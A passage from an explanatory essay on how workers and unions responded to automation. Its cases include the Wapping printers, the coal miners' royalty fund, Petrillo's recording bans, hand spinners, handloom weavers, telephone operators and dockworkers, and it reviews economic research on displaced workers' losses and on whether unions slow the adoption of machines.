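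The strikers picketed Wapping for a year, often clashing violently with the police, but lorries carried the papers out past them. One of the unions, SOGAT, told its members at newspaper wholesalers not to handle the papers. The courts ruled this unlawful and seized the union's assets. Members voted down an offer of about £50 million in redundancy pay during 1986, but the unions gave up in February 1987. The strikers received redundancy payments but did not get their jobs back.

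Publishers in both cities had shown that they could print without the printers, so technology alone cannot explain why the New York printers got jobs for life and the London printers were dismissed. Murdoch had a second plant, a different union willing to staff it, and a law that made dismissing strikers cheap. Promising lifetime jobs cost the New York publishers less than it might seem, because the cost fell whenever a printer retired or died. Powers also settled while his members still had bargaining power. The London unions held out against computer typesetting for longer, and by 1986 their employer no longer needed their consent.

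### Miners: a payment on every ton

John L. Lewis, who led the United Mine Workers from 1920 to 1960, wanted coal companies to mechanise. Since the 1920s he had argued that high wages would force them to buy machines, and that the industry should employ fewer miners and pay them well instead of keeping many in poverty. He therefore asked for a royalty, rather than a veto over cutting and loading machines or extra workers to run them.

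The royalty was originally meant to pay for medical care. Companies in the coalfields deducted money from miners' pay for a company-chosen doctor, and many injured men got hardly any treatment. According to e-WV, the online encyclopedia of West Virginia, the union proposed a royalty of 10 cents a ton in 1945, and the mine owners refused. The miners went on strike on 1 April 1946. President Truman seized the mines, and the strike ended when Lewis and the Interior Secretary, Julius Krug, agreed on 5 cents a ton for a welfare and retirement fund. The owners agreed to continue the fund when they got their mines back in 1947.

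Lewis then raised the rate quickly. A contract reported by TIME in 1952 raised the royalty from 30 to 40 cents a ton and added $1.90 to a basic daily wage of $16.35. The fund had three trustees, one for the union, one for the owners and one who was supposed to be neutral. The third was a close friend of Lewis, so Lewis controlled the fund in practice.

The fund helped many miners at first. Southern Exposure's *Rise and Fall UMW Fund* describes how the fund's doctors searched the mountains for injured miners, some of whom had not left their beds in twenty years, and sent them by train and plane to the best hospitals in the country. By the end of 1955 the fund had provided rehabilitation for 97,000 disabled miners, and about 27,000 of them had gone back to work, mostly outside the mines. It also paid pensions, set up local clinics, and opened ten hospitals in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia.

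### Why the miners' fund ran short

The union had 400,000 working miners in 1945, 200,000 in 1955 and about 90,000 in the early 1960s. The number fell partly because railways and households were switching from coal to oil and gas, and partly because machines let the companies produce the remaining coal with far fewer people. Southern Exposure adds that the machines raised more dust and made the work more dangerous for those who stayed.

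A royalty on output was only a partial defence against this. The fund received 40 cents a ton whether a miner or a machine dug the coal, so a miner who used a machine to raise his output from seven tons a day to fourteen brought in $5.60 instead of $2.80. But if customers bought no more coal than before, the mines needed only half as many miners. The fund's income stayed the same, while the miners who had lost their jobs, and their families, still needed doctors. When coal sales also fell, the fund had less money for all of them.

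Lewis had also stopped raising the royalty, which stayed at 40 cents after 1952 while medical costs went up. In 1960 the trustees cut off health care for anyone who had been out of work for more than a year. About 35,000 miners lost their health cards on one day, along with thousands of widows and other dependants. The fund's income came from royalties on coal that machines helped to produce, and it saved money by dropping miners whom those machines had helped to put out of work.

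These miners had no firm right to complain, because the 1947 agreement did not specify what benefits they would receive, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). The trustees could therefore change the rules as money ran short. In 1962 the fund put its hospitals up for sale, and a Presbyterian mission board bought them for $8 million, most of it from the federal government. Nobody had consulted the miners about the sale, and their leaders ignored them when they held unofficial strikes against it.

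The royalty also gave mines a reason to avoid the union. In the 1930s and 1940s, union mines produced nearly 90 per cent of the country's bituminous (soft) coal. In 1965 Coal Age, a trade magazine, put the figure at 70 to 75 per cent. It attributed much of the decline to union benefits, "particularly" the 40-cent payment, because they gave non-union producers a price advantage. Some small companies signed the union contract but did not pay the royalty. In *Mearns v. Lewis*, the trustees had won a judgment of $28,083 against a mine owner, equal to the royalty on about 70,000 tons. He claimed that union negotiators had called the contract a "formality" and told him they would not insist on full payment. He had an obvious motive to say so, but a union that wanted to keep small mines open also had a motive to make such promises.

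Bad management made matters worse. Tony Boyle, who became the union's president in 1963, left between $14 million and $75 million of the fund's money in accounts that earned no interest, at a bank the union controlled. Seventeen thousand miners and widows sued. In 1971 Judge Gerhard Gesell ordered the fund to appoint new trustees, to stop doing business in ways that benefited the union or the companies, and to decide pensions by consistent rules. He also told it to make clear that people could receive benefits without belonging to the union.

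Even a well-run fund would have struggled, because a shrinking workforce had to support many retired miners. In 1974 the union and the companies split it into separate pension and health funds. By 1992 more than 100,000 retired miners and dependants were at risk of losing their health care, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massey Coal Co. Inc. v. Barnhart*, and Congress passed a law to protect it.

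### Musicians and "canned music"

Unlike the miners, musicians were in a sense producing the machines that replaced them. In the mid-1920s most films were silent, and 22,000 musicians played in American cinemas. Warner Brothers introduced sound equipment in 1926. According to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), an orchestra of fifteen players at $60 a week each cost a cinema $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most $15,000. The equipment could therefore pay for itself in about four months, apart from running costs.

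Cinemas still employed more than 19,000 musicians in 1929. The number fell below 14,000 a year later, and then to around 5,000. Making film soundtracks created only about 200 jobs. These paid $500 a week, but hardly any cinema musicians were good enough to get them. The Depression was also reducing other work for musicians, and there were soon twenty applicants for every vacancy in a symphony orchestra.

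Some branches of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), particularly the one in St Louis, wanted members to refuse to record. Joseph Weber, the union's president, thought this hopeless. He believed that no union could block an invention permanently, and that film companies would offer the best players annual salaries to leave the union. He appealed to audiences instead. From 1929 the union bought advertisements in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines, attacking the "canned music" of sound films. The campaign argued that mechanical music debased the art, and avoided any suggestion that workers were fighting machines. More than three million people sent in coupons to join the union's Music Defense League for free.

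The campaign cost nearly $1 million over two years. Leiter thinks it may have slowed job losses a little, but cinema owners cared more about cost than coupons. The argument about art was also awkward for the musicians who made the soundtracks.

James Petrillo, who led the Chicago branch, argued from 1929 that musicians differed from other displaced workers because they made the thing that replaced them. Writers now say much the same of AI trained on their work. Unlike a miner's coal, which burned once, a record could be played thousands of times, and each playing might take the place of a band. Petrillo concluded that musicians were entitled to withhold their recordings or to charge for the harm the recordings did.

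### The recording ban

Petrillo became the AFM's president in 1940, and on 1 August 1942 he ordered its members to stop making records. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* quotes a magazine report of his claim that recording was ruining the jobs of 60 per cent of members. His main target was radio. Stations filled much of their airtime with records, and some disc jockeys earned large sums from playing them while the musicians were paid nothing.

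A Gallup poll found that 73 per cent of people wanted the government to take legal action to stop Petrillo's ban. But the government had failed to get an injunction, because the courts treated the ban as a labour dispute. The union still let musicians record for the armed forces.

In February 1943 the union proposed that record companies pay a fee on every record into a fund for unemployed musicians. The companies objected that they would be paying people they had never employed. They could wait for a time because they had stockpiled recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many records they could press anyway. Decca gave in that September. Columbia and RCA Victor held out for another year, while the National War Labor Board and then President Roosevelt told the musicians to go back to work. Petrillo refused both. By then Decca was recording almost all the new songs, and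 the other two companies were afraid of losing their stars to it. They settled in November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began.

The royalty ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to 5 cents on a $2 record, or between 0.7 and 2.5 per cent of the price. About 600 companies eventually agreed to pay it. But the settlement raised little from the businesses that Petrillo blamed most. Radio stations bought only about 1 per cent of records, while people at home bought about 80 per cent. A station that played a record every day for a year paid no more for it than a family did, even though the union had never objected to records for use at home.

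The first fund, which the union controlled, collected more than $4.5 million. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 then restricted union control of such funds, and Petrillo called another recording ban, which lasted for most of 1948. That ban ended with a new Music Performance Trust Fund, run by an independent trustee. Record companies paid the fund between 1 and 2.5 per cent of the price of each record, and the money went to musicians, union members or not, who gave free public concerts.

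### Who received the money?

Between 1947 and 1950 the first fund paid for nearly 19,000 performances in schools, veterans' hospitals and other places. These performances provided more than 450,000 single engagements, each costing the fund about $10. Musicians had to play to receive the money, and the union did not try to find and compensate those who had lost work to records. It divided the money among its branches by number of members, at $10.43 per member in the first year, with a lower rate for most members of the three largest branches.

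Many of those members had other careers. Burlingame (1997), in *For the Record*, describes a union dominated by small branches whose members were often dentists, merchants and machinists who played occasionally. He cites a hostile 1956 magazine article calculating that the trust fund had distributed $2,080,000 the previous year among 179,000 people, an average of $11.60 each. Burlingame was writing for an association of recording musicians that had its own quarrel with the union, but Leiter also reports complaints that branches gave the work to favourites and not always to the unemployed.

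A more serious objection came from recording musicians in Los Angeles, who said Petrillo was taking their pay. In June 1955 the union told film companies to stop paying musicians $25 each whenever a studio sold one of their films to television, and to pay the trust fund instead. It had also diverted a 10 per cent pay rise for making records into the fund. By one estimate, the change to film payments cost Los Angeles musicians $2.5 million in nine months. They had no vote on the contracts, and small branches could always outvote them at the union's conventions.

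Petrillo's charge on television did them even more damage. From 1951 he demanded that producers who wanted musicians to record a score pay the fund 5 per cent of the programme's whole budget. On a $50,000 episode, that meant $2,500 before hiring any players. Most producers refused, and used music recorded in Europe or Mexico. By 1955 four-fifths of filmed television programmes had such scores. Like the coal royalty, the charge drove business towards suppliers who did not have to pay it, and in this case the musicians who could have done the work lost out.

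The Los Angeles musicians filed four lawsuits, claiming more than $15 million. In *Atkinson v. Superior Court* (Traynor, 1957), the California Supreme Court summarised their argument that the payments were wages they had earned, and that the union's officers were using the money to win support elsewhere and stay in power. The court decided only that California judges could hear the claims, and the two sides eventually settled for about $3.5 million.

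In effect, the dispute was about what "compensation" meant. Recording musicians saw a payment on a record as pay for making it, while Petrillo saw it as compensation for loss, owed to the musicians whom the record might replace. The recording musicians had a strong claim to the $25 and the pay rise, since employers had agreed to pay these to them personally. Their claim to the royalty was weaker, because they could not easily have won it alone. The ban held partly because the union controlled live music. A player who broke the ban faced expulsion and would then lose work in every unionised club, theatre and hall. Musicians who never made a record had helped to enforce the ban, so they could reasonably expect a share.

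Some Los Angeles players decided the union would never listen. Led by the trumpeter Cecil Read, they formed the Musicians Guild of America in March 1958, and that July the musicians who worked for the major film studios voted 580 to 484 to let it represent them. Petrillo had already announced his retirement. The Guild dropped the 5 per cent charge and got studios to record at least one new score for every thirteen episodes of a television series. It also gave up the studios' permanent orchestras, so some players lost secure jobs.

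The AFM won back the right to represent the studio musicians in 1960, by 473 votes to 408, after adopting many of the Guild's policies. The following year, the two organisations agreed to reunite. Half of the record royalties would go to the musicians who had played on the records, and half would still go to the trust fund for live concerts. Recording musicians also gained a vote on their own contracts. The Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), still operating as it approached its 75th anniversary, traces the union's present pension fund and residual payments back to the strikes of the 1940s.

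## Did displaced workers lose pay?

The printers, miners and musicians all assumed in their bargaining that machines were costing them money. In most of the trades that economic historians have studied closely, somebody did lose, but not always the people working there when the machine arrived. Some trades shrank because young people stopped joining them, while older workers carried on much as before. In others, older workers bore the loss and young people found jobs elsewhere.

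Displaced workers' loss of pay is hard to measure. British censuses in the nineteenth century recorded people's occupations but not their earnings, and the American census first asked about wages in 1940. Average pay for an occupation can also mislead, because a weaver who becomes a labourer no longer counts towards the average for weavers, however much he has lost. Researchers have to trace the same man from one record to the next to find out what became of him, and few studies of past machines do this.

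### Hand spinners

The economic historian Ben Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 per cent of the population, spun wool, cotton or flax on a wheel around 1770. Nearly all were women. Spinning fitted around farm work and brought in money in seasons when there was no other work.

Machines then removed almost all of the labour from spinning cotton. Spinning 100 pounds took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with the spinning mule of 1780, and 300 hours with a powered version around 1795, according to the economists Acemoglu and Johnson in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024).

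Nobody kept unemployment statistics, so Schneider collected more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could get. Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770, found plenty of work for women and reported spinning in more than half of the places he described. In the early 1830s a royal commission on poor relief surveyed parishes, and 1,563 replied. Of these, 14 per cent had no work for women. Another 34 per cent had little or irregular work, and 19 per cent, including some of those same parishes, had only seasonal work.

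Schneider also compared places that appear in both sources. Around 1770 women could find work in all of them, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. More than 40 per cent of these places had spinning work. By the 1830s none reported any spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women. The mills did not provide enough jobs to replace the lost work. In 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

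England's population had roughly doubled in those sixty years, and by 1830 many male farm labourers were short of work too, so some women would probably have struggled to find work even without the mule. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Their replies also count against the theory, which Schneider disputes, that women left paid work because they preferred to stay at home.

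The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond were more optimistic. They thought attacks on spinning machines stopped after 1779 because trade was growing and displaced workers quickly found other jobs, often in weaving. They had in mind the cotton districts, where cheap yarn created a great demand for weavers. But a woman who spun wool in Suffolk could not easily take up cotton weaving in Lancashire.

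Most women who were spinning in 1770 had died by the 1830s, so the shortage of work recorded in the parish survey fell mainly on their daughters and granddaughters, who grew up without a source of income that earlier women had relied on. Schneider's sources describe whether women could find work, but not how much any one spinner lost.

### Handloom weavers

The weavers' real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living, more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson, who draw on data from the economic historian Robert Allen and others, call the collapse incontrovertible. The loss was far larger than in the invented workshop, where skilled weavers lost a fifth of their pay. Cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries.

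It is harder to establish how much of this decline the power loom caused. Few factories had power looms in 1812, when Lancashire crowds attacked them, and by then weavers' pay had been falling for six years. The trade had also become crowded, because weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and it had attracted thousands of people, including former spinners, in the good years between about 1780 and 1800. The war with France then closed off markets, as the weavers complained. Power looms spread during the 1810s, and probably did more to prevent a recovery than to start the decline.

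The spinning machines may also have contributed. They made yarn so cheap that weaving briefly paid very well, and they pushed spinners into weaving. When demand for handwoven cloth weakened, far more people were competing for the work than a generation earlier.

### Output and wages, 1780–1840

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' protests influenced him, although nobody has found direct evidence of this.

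Acemoglu and Johnson explain how output per worker can rise while pay does not. An employer deciding whether to hire someone considers how much that person would add, not the average output of existing workers. In a mill where machines do nearly everything, the average can be very high while another worker would add almost nothing. Workers in general gain if cheaper goods lead to enough hiring at other stages of production, as cheap yarn did for weavers, or if new kinds of work appear. Acemoglu and Johnson think new kinds of work became widespread only after about 1850. They also stress that workers could not legally bargain together for much of this period, and that fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832.

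National figures roughly fit this account. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who had described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause* (2019), Allen says that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. If pay had kept up with output, it would have been about 30 per cent higher by 1840 than it was. Pay did rise in line with output after the middle of the century.

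Economists still disagree about how far real wages fell behind output per worker. Newer estimates of output, published in 2015, show a much smaller gap than Allen found. The answer also depends on which prices wages are compared with. Comparing wages with the prices of what workers bought, such as bread and rent, measures their living standards, but finding out whether employers kept more of the proceeds requires the prices of what workers made. Cloth became much cheaper relative to food, so mill workers could struggle to buy bread even if the mill paid out the same share of its sales in wages as before.

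We can't learn much about displaced workers from either version. Real wages in Britain as a whole rose by 12 per cent, on Allen's figures, during a period when handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half.

### Victorian bootmakers

English bootmaking was mechanised later and more gently. In 1851 the trade employed about 220,000 people, or one worker in thirty. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, which let a worker produce more than four times as much as with the old methods. Faster stitching put pressure on manufacturers to speed up the other steps too. In at least one district, thousands of bootmakers struck for more than a year to keep the machine out. Platypus Economics' *What Victorian Bootmakers Can Teach* describes this history, drawing on research by the economic historian Hillary Vipond.

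Vipond used more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911 to work out which tasks people in bootmaking did. According to her abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs emerged. Total employment was still about 213,000 in 1911. Bootmakers already in the trade rarely lost their place. The number of craftsmen fell because young men stopped taking up the craft.

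Barnett argued that introducing a machine slowly only passes the loss on to later entrants, unless the trade stops recruiting. The bootmakers' craft did stop recruiting, and most of the older men could finish their careers in it. Vipond told Platypus Economics that she thinks the slow pace mattered a great deal.

The total also does not show some losses. England's population doubled over those sixty years, so an industry with the same number of workers had become a much smaller part of the economy. The craft jobs had been spread across the country, but nearly half of the new ones were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, so a young man elsewhere might have had to move to get one.

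Workers who stayed in their trade could also have lost pay. A bootmaker who stitched by hand in 1871 was competing with cheaper machine-made boots and may have had to accept less for each pair, but the census would still have listed him as a bootmaker.

### Telephone operators

The best study of individual workers is about American women who connected telephone calls by hand. By 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young women. Over the next twenty years, AT&T replaced operators with dial telephones and mechanical switches in more than half of its telephone network.

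The switch to dial telephones makes a good natural experiment, because a smaller city usually changed over all at once and similar cities did so at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't get it until March 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers 2,845 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had changed over by 1940.

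Feigenbaum and Gross also had to find the same women ten years later, which was difficult because many had married and changed their names. They did this by matching census records to family trees that people had built on a genealogy website. They then compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in her neighbourhood, and compared operators in cities that changed over with operators in cities that did not.

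| | Women who were operators before the change | Young women in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Work as operators | 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years on | Number of operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent |
| Work of any kind | About 4 points less likely to have a job; about 7 points for those over 25 | No measurable change |
| Usual pay of their occupation | About 5 per cent lower, among those still working | About 1 per cent lower; about 2 per cent for those aged 16 to 20 |

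The machine nearly abolished the operator's job, but the share of operators who stayed fell by only 8 points because most would have left within ten years anyway, often to marry. That drop was still about a third of those who would have stayed. Women over 25 suffered most, as they were the most likely to have made a career of it. More than half of those who lost their switchboard jobs had no job ten years later.

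The pay figure probably understates the loss. No census before 1940 recorded earnings, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each woman the 1940 median pay for her occupation. A former operator who became a badly paid secretary therefore counts as earning the median secretary's pay. The 5 per cent figure also excludes women who stopped working. A government survey from the time covered 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had work elsewhere, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

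The next generation did much better. Among young women who would once have become operators, those aged 21 to 25 often became typists or secretaries, which paid about the same, while teenagers were more likely to wait tables for less. Feigenbaum and Gross think other employers found new uses for the young women who were now available. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper telephone calls can't explain the new jobs, because AT&T usually raised its charges when it introduced dialling.

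The encouraging results for later entrants are statistically much less certain than the results for older operators. The estimated effect on young women's employment is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is more than 0.8 percentage points either way. The lost operator jobs had employed only about 0.7 per cent of these young women, so the study cannot quite rule out that none of those jobs was replaced. It also cannot rule out a change of 10 per cent in young women's wages.

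### Dockworkers

Dockworkers expected the container to cut jobs, and it did. About 70,000 men joined the 1959 strike on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. The ILA's current contract covers about 24,000 container workers, though that figure excludes members who handle other cargo. On the Pacific coast, the number of registered men fell by only a tenth during the 1960s. Britain had more than 50,000 registered dockers when casual hiring ended in 1967, and fewer than 10,000 when Parliament abolished the Dock Labour Scheme in 1989. Neither British figure includes dockers at Felixstowe and other ports outside the Scheme.

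Hourly pay did not fall for the American dockworkers who stayed. The ILA's basic rate was $3.02 an hour in 1962, or about $31 in 2024 prices. Its top basic rate was $39 just before the strike of October 2024. On the Pacific coast, the basic rate rose from $3.19 in 1963 to $4.70 in 1972, an increase of about 8 per cent after inflation.

Hourly rates don't show how much dockworkers earned in a year, and most men at the Pacific coast's hiring halls were short of work by 1971. The rates also don't show what the container itself did to pay, because expensive container ships gave the unions bargaining power. Without that power, the same machinery might have left dockworkers much worse off.

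What happened to the men who left is much less clear. Keesling counted hours and tonnage, Fairley counted registered longshoremen, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded rates and benefits, but none of them followed individual dockers into retirement or another job. A San Francisco longshoreman who retired at 65 with $7,920 probably did well from the agreement. A man of 55 who left the London docks in 1972 with £4,000 may have found a decent job or may never have worked again, and we cannot tell which from the size of the payment.

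### When a firm automates today

Economists can now use tax and payroll records to follow workers from year to year. In *Automatic Reaction*, James Bessen and colleagues (2019) followed workers at Dutch firms that spent heavily on automation. Over the next five years, people who already worked at these firms lost a total of roughly a tenth of one year's earnings, mainly because some of them left and spent time out of work. That average includes workers who stayed, so those who left must have lost considerably more. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the harm fell mostly on older displaced workers, and they cite work by Anders Humlum on industrial robots that found the same.

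More of this evidence concerns trade than machines. When imports from China grew rapidly, demand for many manufacturing workers in richer countries fell. *Places versus People* (2026) reviews studies that followed these workers in the United States, Finland, Germany and Britain. They moved between firms and industries more than comparable workers did, but their earnings grew more slowly. Few people left the affected places. Imports differ from machines because a firm that installs a good machine may grow and hire, while a firm that loses its customers to imports will shrink. But both can make a person's experience in one industry worth less, and the trade studies suggest that changing jobs does not fully make up for that loss.

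Studies that count jobs across the economy tend to be more reassuring. *Technology and jobs* (2022) reviewed 127 studies of industrialised countries since the 1980s, published between 1988 and 2021. It found that technology could destroy a significant number of jobs, but new jobs usually made up for them. The new jobs went mostly to highly skilled people, people in services and people outside production, so a factory worker might not be able to get one.

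### How most people can gain while some never recover

Suppose 100 workers each earn £500 a week. A new machine makes goods cheaper, which is worth £5 a week to each of 98 workers. The other two lose their trade and have to take worse jobs, which leaves each of them £100 a week worse off, even with cheaper goods. The average worker still gains £2.90 a week, and 98 of them have reason to welcome the machine.

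Twenty years later, the two workers have retired. The young people who replaced them in the workforce never learned the old trade and are £5 a week better off, like everybody else. The average gain has risen to the full £5, which looks like a recovery in the national figures even though the two workers never got back the money they lost.

This is why economists who look at the whole country and workers who talk about their own trade can disagree even when both have the facts right, and why gains "in the long run" are little comfort to a middle-aged weaver. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, accept that wages eventually caught up with productivity after the Industrial Revolution, but add that by many estimates this took longer than an average working life.

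It is harder to prove that displaced workers usually suffer permanent losses. Feigenbaum and Gross tracked operators for at most ten years after the switch, and some of those women may have recovered later. Mokyr doubts that technology has ever caused lasting mass unemployment, but Schneider thinks the hand spinners are a clear case. Schneider concedes that they were unusual, because so many people did the work and the machines improved so much.

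The imagined example also assumes that the next generation finds work as good as everyone else's, which depends on what other employers need. The hand spinners' granddaughters often had few jobs to choose from. In American cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after the telephone exchange switched to dialling.

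## Did resistance stop the machines?

None of the workers described so far kept a profitable machine out of a whole industry for good. Some kept one out of a single workplace, or kept it out for the length of a contract. More often they delayed a machine or, failing that, won better terms for working with it.

| Dispute | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computer at the New York Post | Stopped at one newspaper | The publisher got rid of it when the printers asked for half the saving in wages |
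| Fully automated terminals on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts | Stopped until at least 2030 | The dockworkers' contract bars them |
| Threshing machines in southern England | Delayed | Many farmers put their machines away after the 1830 riots |
| Computer typesetting in London | Delayed, then imposed | The employer dismissed about 5,500 strikers |
| Linotype | Came on different terms | Union printers ran it at the hand compositors' rate |
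| Container on the Pacific coast | Came on different terms | Employers paid $29 million into a fund |

Delay is the hardest outcome to prove. A machine can arrive late because workers fought it, or because it was expensive, unreliable or no cheaper than the people it would replace. To separate these causes, a historian needs to know what similar employers did when nobody resisted, and few disputes allow that comparison.

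### Threshing machines after 1830

The threshing machine comes closest, because farmers in the north of Britain adopted it long before most farmers in the south. Collins's *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* dates the first practical machines to Scotland in the 1780s. By 1815 they were standard on most large grain farms in southern Scotland and northern England.

Farmers in the south had less reason to adopt threshing machines quickly. Labourers were plentiful in winter, and if a machine took their work, the parish had to support them. Some parishes paid farmers to keep using the flail, the hand tool for threshing. A Northamptonshire farmer who owned a machine said he ran it only when his men would rather do something else. So the machine was spreading slowly in the south even before anyone rioted.

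After the riots, many southern farmers stopped using their machines, either to placate the labourers or because their landlords told them to. The pause was fairly short. Collins finds that the machines spread faster after 1835, as farms needed more labour for other work, and faster again after 1850, when people were leaving the countryside. He thinks the Poor Law of 1834 may have helped too. It restricted relief outside the workhouse, so an employer often found it cheaper to keep a man on than to support his whole family inside it. A century after the first machines appeared, they threshed nearly all of Britain's corn.

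But the riots had a longer-lasting effect on how farmers used the machines. At first, many threshed only their wheat by machine and left the barley for men with flails. According to Collins, employers were still careful in the 1860s not to displace too many labourers at once.

The economists Caprettini and Voth, whose data linked the machines to the riots, have suggested a much longer delay. In the abstract of a 2019 draft, they report that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. Their conclusions published in 2020 do not include this finding. It would also be hard to interpret, because riots were most common where farmers already had machines, so fewer farmers there still needed to buy one, and the same areas often had more labourers than work. The riots probably delayed machine threshing in the south by several years, but the evidence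 for a delay of decades is much weaker.

### Do unions slow the adoption of machines?

Economists have a standard argument that strong unions deter employers from buying machines, called the hold-up problem. Suppose a machine costs £1 million and will save an employer £1.3 million. Once the money is spent, a strong union can demand half of the saving. The employer would then keep £650,000 and lose £350,000 overall, so an employer who expects this does not buy the machine. Bargaining beforehand solves the problem, because the two sides can then divide the £300,000 gain and both benefit. This is one advantage of a fixed-price buyout like the Pacific dockworkers' in 1960.

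The opposite argument, that unions speed up mechanisation, is also old. If a union pushes up pay, a machine that replaces workers saves more money, so employers will want it sooner. The miners' leader John L. Lewis counted on this when he used high wages to make coal companies mechanise.

Since theory allows either result, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, looked at survey answers from more than 20,000 European workplaces. About a quarter had official employee representation, such as a union or a works council, which employees elect to deal with management. Within the same country and industry, workplaces with representation were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots than those without. The gap shrank to 1.4 points once the economists allowed for other differences, such as the number of employees. With the same adjustments, the gap was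 3.8 points for software that analyses data. Only 7 per cent of all workplaces used robots, while 45 per cent used such software.

A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether representation or robots came first. Belloc and colleagues therefore compared Italian firms just above and just below the 15-employee threshold, above which workers gain the right to representation. Representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 points and had no clear effect on purchases of robots. The results varied somewhat with the method of calculation, but they gave no sign that representation discouraged employers from buying either technology.

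Other research has found that it can. Belloc and colleagues cite a study of German plants in which works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except where many jobs were physically demanding. They also cite several studies that link unions to lower investment in equipment and others that find no link. In the United States, firms where a union narrowly won a workplace election had 8.7 per cent fewer patents three years later than they would otherwise have had. But patents measure invention rather than the adoption of machines, which docks and newspapers usually buy from other firms.

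Worker representation may matter more for which machines employers buy and which workers they keep. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) studied German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. German works councils cannot bargain over wages directly, but they can object to a dismissal, and only a labour court can overrule them. Findeisen and colleagues matched production workers at each plant with similar workers at plants without robots, then compared the robots' effects on workers at plants with and without a council.

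| | Difference associated with a works council |
|---|---|
| Worker still at the same plant | About 4 percentage points more likely |
| Worker aged 55 or over still in any job | About 2 points more likely |
| Pay of workers in routine manual jobs who stayed | About 3.5 per cent higher |
| Share of staff in training when the robots arrived | About 15 points higher, up from 5 before |
| Robots per worker | No clear difference |
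| Output (value added) per worker afterwards | About 30 per cent higher, up from about 12 before |

The pay result came from avoiding cuts, since routine workers lost pay at plants without a council and kept roughly the same pay at plants with one. Plants with a council were no less likely to adopt robots, but they tended to buy larger, more productive ones. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a council makes the employer take some account of the harm to displaced workers, so a robot that would displace many workers for a small gain is no longer worth buying.

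The first three results are stronger because they come from tracking the same workers over time. The rest come from comparing fewer than 300 plants, and Findeisen and colleagues do not treat them as proof of cause and effect. Well-run firms may simply be more likely to have both a council and good robots. None of these findings can be applied directly to American dockworkers, whose unions bargain over pay, call strikes and have sometimes controlled hiring.

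### Do unions make American ports slow?

On the Pacific coast, the dockworkers' union, the ILWU, has for the most part not kept automation out, although critics often blame the dockworkers' unions for doing so and for making American ports slow. In 2019 the ILWU's Los Angeles branch appealed against a development permit to try to stop APM Terminals from automating its terminal. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019) and a longer letter sent with it, the employers replied that the union had accepted in 2008 that they had the right to automate, and had never challenged that right in arbitration.

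In the 2008 contract, the ILWU again accepted automation in return for work, in this case maintaining and repairing the new equipment at most terminals. The contract acknowledges that robotic terminals displace "traditional longshore work and workers". In 2019 the employers named two automation projects that had gone ahead under it, both in Southern California, along with the one the union was fighting. If employers were free to automate and most had not, they must have had reasons other than union resistance, such as the cost.

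The Pacific Maritime Association also argued that technology had created work. It reported that between 2002 and 2018 ILWU jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach rose by more than 60 per cent, total wages there by more than 107 per cent, and a longshore worker's average annual pay by 59 per cent, from $107,781 to $171,110. After inflation, average pay rose by about 14 per cent.

These figures are somewhat inconsistent. If jobs rose by 60 per cent and pay by 59 per cent, total wages should have reached about two and a half times their old level, but they reached only slightly more than double. The figures probably cover different groups of workers or count jobs in different ways. They also start in 2002, when the new technology was barcode scanners, satellite tracking and software that reads container numbers. So they describe two busy ports over sixteen years, and provide very little evidence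 about the effects of driverless machines.

In its 2023 video, the Atlantic union blamed automation for the loss of about 600 jobs at terminals around Los Angeles. Neither side is neutral, but both could be right, because an automated terminal can employ fewer people while growing trade creates more jobs at nearby terminals.

Employers' figures on jobs and pay do not show that union resistance has made American ports unproductive, because they do not measure how fast a terminal works or what it costs to move each container. An employer might automate to save on wages and get a terminal that is no faster than before. A fair test would compare automated and conventional terminals that handle ships of similar size, have similar space to stack containers, and can move containers out by road and rail equally quickly.

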